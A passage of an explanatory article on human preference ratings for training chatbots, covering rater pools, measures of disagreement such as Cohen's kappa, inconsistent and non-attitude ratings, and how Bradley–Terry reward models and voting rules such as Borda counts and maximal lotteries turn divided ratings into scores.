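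This result calls for caution because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the standard Llama answer. People chose it 61% of the time in the US and 35% in India, so the comparison omits a considerable difference between the countries. That difference could reflect the quality of the translations rather than people's values.

Excluding these choices also leaves few per person. An American would typically have made about 14 choices on the two main dimensions of values, or seven on each if the requests were evenly divided. Removing 61% leaves about three per dimension. People who picked among three answers at random would also get widely differing scores, so some of the variety within countries may be noise. The respondents were also judging other people's requests, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents might have used different criteria for their own.

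The survey's other main finding is that when 21 language models answered the same requests, a set of four answers from one model included at least one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws strength from faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers raters see are secular, religious raters can't express a preference for an answer based on faith, so hiring more of them won't help.

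Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the 15% figure to 60%. Models the researchers then trained on such varied answers also became much better at learning a particular set of values. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers in that experiment, so the experiment shows that varied answers make preferences easier to learn, but not how much human raters would benefit from them.

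### Choosing a better pool

A developer worried that raters' backgrounds change their ratings could recruit a representative pool, a diverse pool, or people who share the user's situation. These approaches can require very different teams.

A representative pool has the same mix of people as a larger population. It is a sensible choice if the developer wants to estimate what that population prefers on average, but the developer first has to choose the population. American adults may differ from a chatbot's users, and both may differ from the people who ask about visas. A minority also makes up the same small share of a representative pool as it does of the population. If 4% of users depend on a work visa, a perfectly representative team of 100 would include four such people, and the other 96 could outvote them.

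A diverse pool deliberately includes a larger share of people from small groups than the population does. DICES did this so that researchers could compare groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a much larger effort, which recruited 23,404 people in the UK and US to compare 28 models. The participants were spread across 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics.

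Even a large dataset can leave few votes for each comparison when researchers divide it by raters' backgrounds. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses data from the same project, which by then held about 174,000 votes. Republicans cast 2,998 votes on the 15 models in its analysis, an average of about 29 for each possible pair. That may be enough to identify a bad model, but not to determine which of two closely matched models Republicans prefer.

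Recruiting diverse raters also achieves little if the developer discards information about who gave each rating. Averaging all the raters' choices would then produce one result for everyone, though small groups would count somewhat more than before.

For some requests, it would help more to find raters who share the user's situation than raters who share the user's age or race. Somebody who has held a job on a work visa knows why flatly refusing to work weekends might be dangerous. Maurer and colleagues similarly suggest that many women from different backgrounds should label texts containing slurs aimed at women. Demographic categories are a rough substitute for this kind of experience, and matching strangers by them barely helped in Li and colleagues' experiment.

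Matching raters to users by situation is harder than filling demographic quotas, because the developer has to know about the user's situation as well as the rater's. It could ask raters whether they have managed staff, cared for a relative or worked on a visa. But the user who made the weekend-work request didn't mention a visa, so the developer wouldn't know to choose a rater who had held one.

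## What disagreement between raters means

Whichever raters a developer chooses, some of them will disagree about the weekend-work request. If one prefers the ready-made message and another prefers the sympathetic advice, the developer's records show only that their choices differed. One of them may have been careless, the request may have two sensible readings, or neither rater may have had a strong preference. Each case calls for a different response, so the developer needs a way to tell them apart.

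### Agreement and chance

An agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters, or a rater and a researcher, choose the same answer. The rate was 72.6% among InstructGPT's training raters and about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. These rates sound better than they are, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

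κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers and agree on 73. If each picks the left-hand answer half the time, chance would produce about 50 agreements. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46. On the same assumption, Anthropic's 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26.

Correcting for chance matters most when nearly every item deserves the same label. *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use remembered preferences, had two people check 400 invented situations. In one check they agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010 because both approved almost everything, and chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. They disagreed about nine situations and apparently never objected to the same one. A developer who pays raters to catch rare harmful answers would learn more from kappa than from the agreement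 rate.

An average also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs. If 84% of raters favoured one answer in every pair, two raters would agree about 73% of the time. They would agree just as often if raters were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, which would leave more than half the pairs with no favourite. A developer who buys one rating per pair can't tell which of these describes its data.

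### Five reasons for disagreeing

Two raters could disagree about the weekend-work request for at least five reasons:

- **Carelessness.** One rater skims the ready-made message and doesn't notice that it agrees to work on Sunday.
- **An ambiguous request.** One thinks the user wants something to send, and the other thinks the user wants advice on whether to refuse.
- **Different meanings of "helpful".** Both think the user wants to refuse. One looks for information about employment law, while the other looks for emotional support or for steps the user can take today.
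- **Different values.** Both want a message the user can send, but one thinks a blunt refusal is disrespectful and the other thinks it is overdue.
- **No opinion.** The answers are two polite messages that differ by a few words, and the raters pick one because they have to.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the material, the task or the rater, and separates systematic variation from random variation. The causes can also combine. For example, people from different groups may read an ambiguous request differently. The difference between systematic and random variation probably matters most for training, because misreadings that raters share don't cancel out.

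There is some evidence that carelessness causes disagreement between raters. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read pairs of answers before choosing, and raters who agreed with each other had more often re-read the text. But raters who switched back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed more often. These raters don't seem to have been careless, and the researchers think they were undecided. Difficult pairs may have caused both the switching and the disagreement.

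### What the disputed answers look like

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement in two public collections of ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has four raters for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. They counted a pair as disputed if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two raters strongly preferred opposite answers, which is hard to explain by indifference.

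Three of the researchers then examined 50 disputed pairs from each collection and recorded the likely causes of each disagreement. The table leaves out the rarest causes. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
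| Layout | Lists or headings in a comparison of two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program) | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | A mathematics answer that recommends the wrong method | 14% | 24% |
| Taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | How much physics to use in explaining Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
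| Ways of refusing | Two different objections to a question's prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from mistakes by raters. Their method can't fully support this, because they inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the raters, and the answers don't show whether a rater was paying attention. They also sampled only disputed pairs, so the study doesn't show whether differences in length are any less common when raters agree. And they were only moderately consistent in naming causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

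Still, the table makes it hard to believe that disagreement is mostly noise. It also suggests that "preference" covers both matters of taste and judgments about what a user needs. Two people can disagree about which bean poem is funnier and both be right. But someone who has just overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" has a particular level of knowledge, and one explanation will suit them better. Raters prefer different explanations because they don't know what the user needs.

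### The reasons raters give

Raters hired through Scale AI scored the HelpSteer2 answers and also explained why they preferred one answer to the other, usually in about four sentences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 6,618 of these explanations. Raters discussed helpfulness or understanding in about 78% of them, correctness or completeness in 61%, coherence or clarity in 30%, and length in 24%. They discussed how informative the answers were in nearly 64%, but empathy in only 0.5%.

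These raters seem to have judged answers mostly by how informative and accurate they were. But their guidelines told them to prioritize following instructions, then correctness, layout and clarity. They had also just scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and length, and people tend to explain themselves in the terms they've been given. Wang and colleagues think raters rarely commented on style because they followed the guidance and concentrated on substance. Other possible explanations are that raters knew which reasons would sound acceptable, or that few of the requests called for sympathy.

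A bigger problem for understanding disagreement is that the analysis left out the dissenters' explanations. It used only one explanation per pair, always from a rater whose choice matched the overall result. The researchers collected 24,698 usable explanations, and comparing the two sides of each disputed pair would be a good use of them.

Raters could declare both answers invalid but could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage them from avoiding a choice. Some nevertheless wrote that the answers were equal. The guidelines told raters who saw no other difference to choose the shorter answer. Some recorded preferences may therefore come from raters who had no preference and chose the shorter answer because of this rule.

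The raw ratings had a kappa of 0.489, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, and then dropped pairs whose average rating was zero. Kappa rose to 0.878. This filtering is reasonable for training data, since a pair with no clear winner gives a reward model little information about which answer is better. But the higher kappa covers only the ratings that were kept, so it is a poor measure of how well the raters agreed. If only one of four raters had noticed something about the user, the first step would have removed that rating.

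### Raters who disagree with themselves

Asking people to choose again is one way to test whether a choice reflects a lasting preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten people do this after three days, and only 68.0% of their choices matched, slightly below the rate at which InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another. The participants were judging answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted.

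The result is a little better than it looks, because some of the 24 mismatches may be preferences that faded rather than reversed. In each of the 75 comparisons, participants had first preferred one answer, so calling the two "about the same" the second time counted as a mismatch. With so few comparisons, the true percentage of matches could plausibly be anywhere from the high 50s to the high 70s. Because of the inconsistency, the researchers built and tested their model only on choices that people had marked as "much better".

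People may change their answers because they never had an opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers have neglected this possibility. It draws on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers can shift a lot when a survey includes "I don't know" as an option.

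The researchers distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. In a well-known example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference still contains some information to learn from. Someone who would choose answer A in three-quarters of situations has a weak preference for A, and the researchers accept that training on it can be defensible.

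Their other two categories are measurement artifacts, such as a rater misreading the scale, and genuine preferences. They recommend discarding or downweighting non-attitudes, asking better questions when preferences are constructed, and fixing the task when it produces artifacts. They don't think all ratings are suspect. People probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and comparing two concrete answers is often easier than stating a view on an abstract political question.

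### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues first tested these ideas on PRISM, whose participants scored answers to their own messages on a slider. They searched for near-identical requests from the same person and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (19.91%) were inconsistent.

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 44 had exactly the same request, answer and model. The researchers classified these by hand:

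- They called 25 non-attitudes. One person said "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100.
- They called 14 constructed preferences. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- They called four measurement artifacts. In one, the chatbot merely repeated the user's question and received scores of 47 and 1.
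- They called one a genuine but unsettled preference. Someone gave 63 and 85 to an answer that agreed with a political opinion.

The figure of 19.91% overstates how inconsistent the ratings were. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different answers, which is what raters are supposed to do.

This problem is clearer in a further check in the paper's appendix, which lists 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold and an inconsistency rate of 54.94%. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, most of which began with several models answering the same message. Four answers make six pairs, so the opening messages alone could supply up to about 48,000 pairs. The higher rate is therefore probably largely due to people liking one model's answer more than another's. This may also explain the researchers' claim that a typical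 PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs.

Even the 44 exact repeats may not all show a change of mind over time. Kirk and colleagues report that, after the opening message, PRISM displayed two answers from the same model together. Both could easily be "You're welcome!", and a rater who saw two identical replies might have scored one and ignored the other. In several of the published examples, one of the two scores is exactly 50, which would fit an untouched slider if sliders started in the middle.

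The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. They coded an exchange as a non-attitude largely because they could think of no plausible preference about it, so their finding that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes follows almost directly from their coding. They acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently, and that they can't observe what raters were thinking. They examined 44 cases, all selected because the scores were inconsistent, so the 57% they called non-attitudes isn't an estimate for ratings in general.

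### Changing the wording

The other test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests among these. Scores for the paired requests were at least 15 points apart in 240 of 673 cases (35.66%).

Here too, the headline figure includes gaps that the researchers expected. In four of the seven pairs, they thought one request was clearly worse, and by the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 gaps matched that judgment. Their stricter count, which excludes these gaps and the smaller differences, is 78 cases, or 11.6%.

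They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, but 16.7% of people's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to a pair of requests for help with dangerously manipulating a nuclear reactor. The first was about overriding "boron control systems" and ignoring alarms, and the second was about "manipulating boron levels" to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

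In two of the pairs, these swings almost cancelled out. In one, which asked how to find security weaknesses in an app, about 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. The reactor averages differed by about 15 points, at 79.6 and 64.7. Hiring more raters would reduce the effect of random swings on the average, but it wouldn't remove the shift in the reactor scores.

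That shift is an error only if the reactor requests are equivalent. A rater might see maximising power as a reckless engineering goal but ignoring alarms as sabotage. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. In a follow-up survey, about 13% of participants changed their score by 15 points or more when the wording changed, but the survey had only 15 participants, so it can't settle the matter.

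Other evidence suggests that new wording doesn't always reduce agreement. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten raters judged 650 items under differently phrased instructions, and agreement stayed high, with a kappa of about 0.80. The paper cites an earlier study in which agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.72 when the guidelines were paraphrased. Both studies changed the instructions rather than the requests, so they don't contradict the reactor result, but they suggest that raters can still agree on a well-defined task after some rephrasing.

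### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to show that inconsistency affects overall verdicts. They grouped the *PluriHarms* requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same person's scores

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much across self-harm requests as across requests picked at random. The half of raters with lower ratios scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict on whether each request scored above 50. According to the paper's main text, filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

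A high ratio may often show that a rater is distinguishing between requests rather than scoring them inconsistently, which would make this result less alarming. Li, Mire and their colleagues deliberately created requests at different levels of harm, and the ones they selected cover the whole range. Suppose three self-harm requests ask how to support a friend, which objects are dangerous, and how to hurt oneself. A rater who sensibly scores them 5, 50 and 95 would get a higher ratio than one who scores all three 95, if the two raters' other scores varied equally. People who score nearly everything in a theme close to 100 also have little room to vary, which could explain part of the link between low ratios and harsh scores.

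The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the appendix, where using only the low-inconsistency raters changed 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%) and using only the high-inconsistency raters changed 11. The 18.6% may combine both results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, or it may be a share of a smaller set of requests. Even the 17 changes still need to be compared with the results from randomly chosen halves of the raters, because most of the requests were borderline by design and some verdicts would change whichever half was used.

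The researchers also found that age, education, income, politics, experience of online abuse and several psychological measures did little to predict who would have a high ratio. They conclude that developers can't solve the problem by screening out particular kinds of people. The analysis included 97 raters, so it could have missed small effects. If the ratio partly measures how finely people distinguish between requests, the finding applies to that ability as well.

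### The replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against attributing inconsistent ratings to inattention, because inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and rate clear items consistently. They report no figures for these raters, so this argument is difficult to judge. They also point out that inconsistency depends on wording and subject matter, but inattentive people may be especially likely to react to a single alarming word.

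Another objection is that errors average out over many ratings, or that better statistical models can allow for unreliable raters. The researchers answer that averaging doesn't remove systematic effects, which the reactor pair supports if its two requests are equivalent. The researchers also say that a statistical model must distinguish a weak preference from no preference at all, because giving less weight to a non-attitude doesn't make it informative. They further argue that inconsistency makes harm ratings too lenient, but this argument relies on the doubtful ratio.

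To keep costs down, they suggest repeating a small share of items. Repeating 5% of a batch of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to raise suspicion but not to be sure. On 20 repeated items with two possible answers, someone who clicks at random will match their earlier answers on 14 or more about 6% of the time. Someone who normally repeats 70% of their choices will match on fewer than 14 about 39% of the time.

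They concede that nobody knows how common non-attitudes are in the data that companies use, and that human ratings may become less important as other training methods spread. They also did not compare reward models trained with and without the inconsistent ratings. Whether removing those ratings would improve a chatbot is, in their words, "an open empirical question". Their evidence shows that some raters give contradictory scores, occasionally wildly contradictory ones, but not that this has made any particular model worse.

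### Consistent raters who mean different things

Asking raters the same questions again can reveal guessing, boredom and fleeting opinions, but not cases where each rater consistently applies a different meaning of "helpful", as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

Suppose three raters see the same three answers to the weekend-work request. One takes "helpful" to mean informative and chooses an explanation of the legal limits on working hours. Another takes it to mean supportive and chooses the sympathetic answer. The third takes it to mean actionable and chooses the ready-made message. If the developer shows them the same answers a month later, all three may make the same choices again. Each would then get a perfect consistency score, even though no two of them agreed either time.

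The raters may want the same things from a chatbot but have understood one word in the instructions differently. Explaining the word would then be the remedy, and more detailed guidelines can raise agreement considerably. A developer that looked only at the raters' scores would conclude that their preferences really differ, and might train a chatbot to suit each type of person.

Raters can also be consistent without being accurate. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) compared people with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each scoring the sections of 50 research papers twice. The model's two sets of scores matched more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.952 against 0.891 for the people. The researchers warn that this doesn't make the model more accurate, because it could repeat the same bias every time.

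To find out whether raters mean different things by "help", a developer has to look at the pattern of their choices or talk to them. A statistical method called differential item functioning is used to find questions that two groups answer differently even though they otherwise answer alike. If two groups of raters agree about coding and recipes but disagree whenever a user sounds upset, they may have different ideas of what help means in a crisis. But the statistics would look much the same if they shared an idea of help and differed in their values about how much comfort a machine should offer.

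Interviews can separate them, because raters can explain what they thought the instruction meant. The researchers suggest interviewing 10 to 20 people as part of their most thorough and expensive level of checking. A cheaper step would be to give raters an "unsure" option and not penalise them for using it, so they don't have to invent a preference. Summaries like those Project Lily's contractors write could also help. If the three raters all wrote "a way to say no to the boss" and still chose differently, they would be disagreeing about what counts as help, not about the user.

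## How many ratings become one score

When raters disagree about the weekend-work request, the reward model still gives each answer a single score. The usual formula for turning raters' choices into scores can give the highest score to an answer that most raters ranked second.

### The formula

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. Chess ratings work on the same principle. It assumes that every answer has a score, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

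P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), where e is about 2.718, turns any number z into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Nobody knows the scores in advance, so training has to find scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Ouyang and colleagues used this loss function for InstructGPT:

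loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K, 2)) × E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

- x is the request, y_w is the answer the rater preferred (the winner) and y_l is the other one (the loser).
- θ stands for all the reward model's parameters, and r_θ(x, y) is the score it gives to answer y.
- K is the number of answers the rater ranked, and C(K, 2) is the number of pairs among them. Dividing by it stops a request with nine answers from counting six times as much as a request with four.
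- log is the natural logarithm, and E means the average over the whole dataset of comparisons.

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the pair adds −log σ(1), or 0.31, to the loss. If the scores are reversed, it adds 1.31. Training changes θ in small steps to reduce the total loss. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the loss. The researchers shifted the scores so that the answers raters had written themselves averaged zero.

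The formula has no variable for the rater, so if one person prefers a ready-made message and another prefers sympathy, it treats their choices as two noisy measurements of the same difference in score between the two responses.

### Three answers to the weekend-work request

Suppose the chatbot writes three answers to the request. The first, the script, is a message to the boss, ready to send. The second, the support answer, sympathises and gives advice but contains no message. The third, the blend, is a message with some sympathy and advice around it. Sixty percent of the raters rank the script first, the blend second and the support answer last. The other 40% think a bare message ignores how the user feels, so they rank the blend first, the support answer second and the script last.

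| Answer | Wins against script | Wins against blend | Wins against support | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Blend | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| Support | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

Raters prefer the script to each of its rivals by 60 to 40, but the blend gets the highest score. These scores imply that raters would choose the script over the blend only 42% of the time, although 60% of raters chose the script.

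The formula gets this wrong because no three scores can reproduce all three results. Everyone prefers the blend to the support answer, so the blend has to score far above it. If the script scored above the blend, it would be even further above the support answer, but 40% of raters prefer the support answer to the script. The closest overall fit gives the blend the highest score.

If the developer removes the support answer, the script gets the higher score. Raters prefer it 60 to 40 in the only comparison left, which puts it ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This happens even though no rater has changed their mind and nobody had ranked the support answer first.

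Adding answers can change the winner too. If the chatbot had written four almost identical scripts, and ties between them counted as half a win, each script would have an average win rate of 0.54 and the blend would have 0.52. Raters usually don't choose which answers they see, so some of the result depends on what the chatbot happened to write.

A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version, so it doesn't necessarily give the top-scoring answer every time. In theory, training multiplies the earlier version's probability of giving an answer by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly training favors high scores. If the three answers started out equally likely and β is 1, the chatbot would give the blend 51% of the time, the script 38% and the support answer 11%. If β is 10, it would give the blend about 96% of the time.

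### When each comparison has one rater

In the example, many raters judge the same three answers, but most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater. If that rater was one of the 60% who ranked the script first, the data for this request would contain only that ranking.

A reward model has to score answers it wasn't trained on, so it can't just memorise each rater's order. It is trained on many similar requests, ranked by different people, to produce scores that fit their rankings overall. This averages the raters' judgements across requests instead of within one.

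If three different people each judge one pair instead, the script has a 36% chance of winning both its comparisons, and the blend has a 40% chance of winning both of its own. In the remaining 24% of cases, the script beats the blend, the blend beats the support answer, and the support answer beats the script. Scores can't represent a circular ranking like this, so all three answers would get the same score.

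*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows the majority when a single person labels each comparison. But the majority on each comparison is then just that one person, and someone else might have chosen differently.

### The Borda count

The blend's win is an example of a general result that *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves about hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as the rater's identity, mood or interpretation of the guidelines, or which of two sets of guidelines they were following. When there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is how often raters prefer an answer to each alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

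The Borda count is also an old voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. If 100 raters vote on the weekend-work answers, the script gets 120 points, the blend 140 and the support answer 40. Dividing each total by 200, the maximum, gives the win rates in the table.

The proof makes three assumptions:

1. There is unlimited data.
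2. Raters are equally likely to compare any two answers.
3. The reward model can give any score to any answer, so fitting one answer well never forces it to misjudge another.

The example's result depends on the second assumption. If raters compared the script with the blend more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs, the script would win.

The third is false for any real reward model, which has to describe answers by features they share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) examined how voting principles apply to RLHF when a score is a weighted sum of such features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that, with such scores, the usual kind of training can rank answer B above answer A even when every rater prefers A. Without the restriction to weighted sums, Bradley–Terry scores never overrule a unanimous preference, though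 they can still overrule a majority. The proof for weighted sums uses a specially constructed case, so it doesn't show how often unanimous preferences are overruled in practice. Researchers have since found that changing how much weight each comparison gets can prevent both failures.

The voting analogy is also limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can write endless variations on an answer, and its answers change during training.

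### Whether the compromise is a fault

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, think it is. They use the same pattern of preferences as the weekend-work example, but with five people choosing a favourite colour. Three put blue first, but red wins the Borda count. The researchers argue that a chatbot should return blue, because most people prefer it to each alternative, and that adding a colour nobody puts first shouldn't change the result.

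This argument is strong if raters are voting on what they want for themselves, but weaker if they are guessing what an absent person wants. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user who wrote the weekend-work request wants a script and a 40% chance that they want support. The script then has a 40% chance of being the user's last choice, while the blend has none. Someone who couldn't ask the user might sensibly choose the blend.

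But if users are divided in the same way as raters, only 40% would get their favourite answer from the blend, compared with 60% from the script. Someone who wanted two lines to paste into an email would have to find them in an answer that also offers sympathy.

The best choice depends on how much people lose by getting their second choice, and rankings don't record that. Suppose the script's supporters value the script at 10, the blend at 8 and the support answer at 0, while the others value the blend at 10, the support answer at 9 and the script at 0. The blend's average value is then 8.8 and the script's is 6. But if the script's supporters value the blend at only 1, its average drops to 4.6, and the script has the higher average. Every rater would rank the answers in the same order in both cases, so the reward model would learn the same scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons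 alone can't, in general, reveal which answer has the highest average value.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss by dividing the average value of the best possible policy by that of the policy training produces. In the second case, a chatbot that always gave the blend would have a distortion of 6/4.6, or about 1.3. The paper describes the single set of scores as belonging to a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everybody's choices. In the example, this user ranks the blend first, the script second and support third, an order none of the raters gave.

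Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an example where following the majority is the problem. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to American colleges, and asks its customers whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Most of its customers are well off and prefer other information, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This slightly benefits the majority but does great harm to the students who needed the money. With only two options, the Borda count and majority rule give the same result, so switching to majority rule would not help these students.

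The Borda count isn't always harmful. If hidden differences between raters just add the same sort of random noise to every answer, the scores will generally rank answers by their average value. Tiredness might have roughly this effect, but the weekend-work raters' differences don't, because they affect the script much more than the blend.

### Scores that keep the spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version of their method, the reward model learns an average μ and a spread s for each answer, and the chance that A beats B is

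Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. This can describe the weekend-work raters almost perfectly. If the script has an average of 25 and a spread of 100, the blend has 0 and 0.1, and the support answer has −1 and 0.1, the formula gives very nearly the 60%, 60% and 100% in the table. The script now has the highest average, and its huge spread shows that raters are divided about it.

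The developer still has to decide what to do about the spread. A chatbot trained on the averages would give the script, while one trained to avoid answers that might score very badly would give the blend. The spread also doesn't show why raters disagreed, so careless ratings could make a good answer look risky.

The researchers tested their method on Anthropic's 2022 data, which combines ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one when the request was a jailbreak, meaning that it was designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model did so for 25% of the jailbreaks. Two versions of a reward model that learns a range of scores for each answer did so for 31% and 32% when the researchers used the average score. When they used the low end of the range instead, the figures fell to 20% and 13%, while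 accuracy in judging helpfulness dropped only from 68% to 66%. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on these scores.

### Recording how much raters disagree

A developer could get several ratings for each pair and train the reward model on the split, but the blend would still score highest. With the usual loss function, a label of "60% prefer the script" has exactly the same effect as 60 separate votes for the script and 40 against.

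Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would make the script win, but it would also treat a 60 to 40 split as unanimous, so the reward model would learn nothing about the disagreement. The majority in a small panel also often differs from the majority of all raters. If 60% of all raters prefer the script, a panel of five will still favour the blend about 32% of the time.

Extra ratings are more useful for finding requests that raters disagree about. The developer can then handle those requests differently, for example by training the chatbot to ask what the user wants. The main drawback is cost. At AlpacaFarm's rate of $0.25 a comparison, five ratings on each of 10,000 pairs would cost $12,500. The same money would buy single ratings on 50,000 different pairs, which might improve the reward model more in other ways.

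### Changing whose ratings count

Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority group, that group's ratings might count for more. A developer could go further and choose a jury for each kind of request, then use only the jury's ratings or a model's predictions of them. The script needs the support of more than two-thirds of the jury to win the Borda count, so replacing a few jurors could change the result. The developer would need to know something about each rater, collect enough ratings from each kind of juror, and justify its choice of jury.

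Another approach is to choose the answer with the highest value for its worst-off group. Suppose the script's supporters value the blend at only 1. The script gives the other group 0, the support answer gives the script's supporters 0, and the blend gives the worse-off group 1. This rule would choose the blend, even though the blend's average value is lower than the script's. In the college example, it would probably keep the information about Pell Grants.

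This protects people whom a majority would overlook. But the developer has to identify the groups and compare how strongly they feel, and rankings don't contain that information. A very small group could also determine the answer for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Raters might also exaggerate if they know how their ratings will be combined. Under the Borda count, the script's supporters could help it by falsely ranking the blend below the support answer. If slightly more than a third of them did this, the script would win. But they would have to know the rival answers and what other people thought of them, which an ordinary rater seldom does.

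### Drawing lots

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a voting rule called a maximal lottery. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the chatbot always gives that answer. If the majorities form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, the chatbot varies its answers, with probabilities chosen so that no other mixture would beat this one in a majority vote. For the weekend-work request, it would always give the script, whether or not the support answer was on the list. This fixes what the researchers dislike about the Borda count, but the 40% who ranked the script last would get it every time.

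*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims instead for answers in proportion to each group's share of the population. For this request, that could mean giving the script 60% of the time and the blend 40%. This is fairer in one sense, since neither group always loses. But the chatbot would choose at random, without knowing which group the user belonged to. If users are divided like raters, 52% would get their favourite answer, compared with 60% if everyone got the script.

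### Personal reward models

A personal reward model avoids the compromise by learning what each person likes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues tried a cautious version on the ratings from Meta's five-country project. Raters disagreed most about whether answers should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

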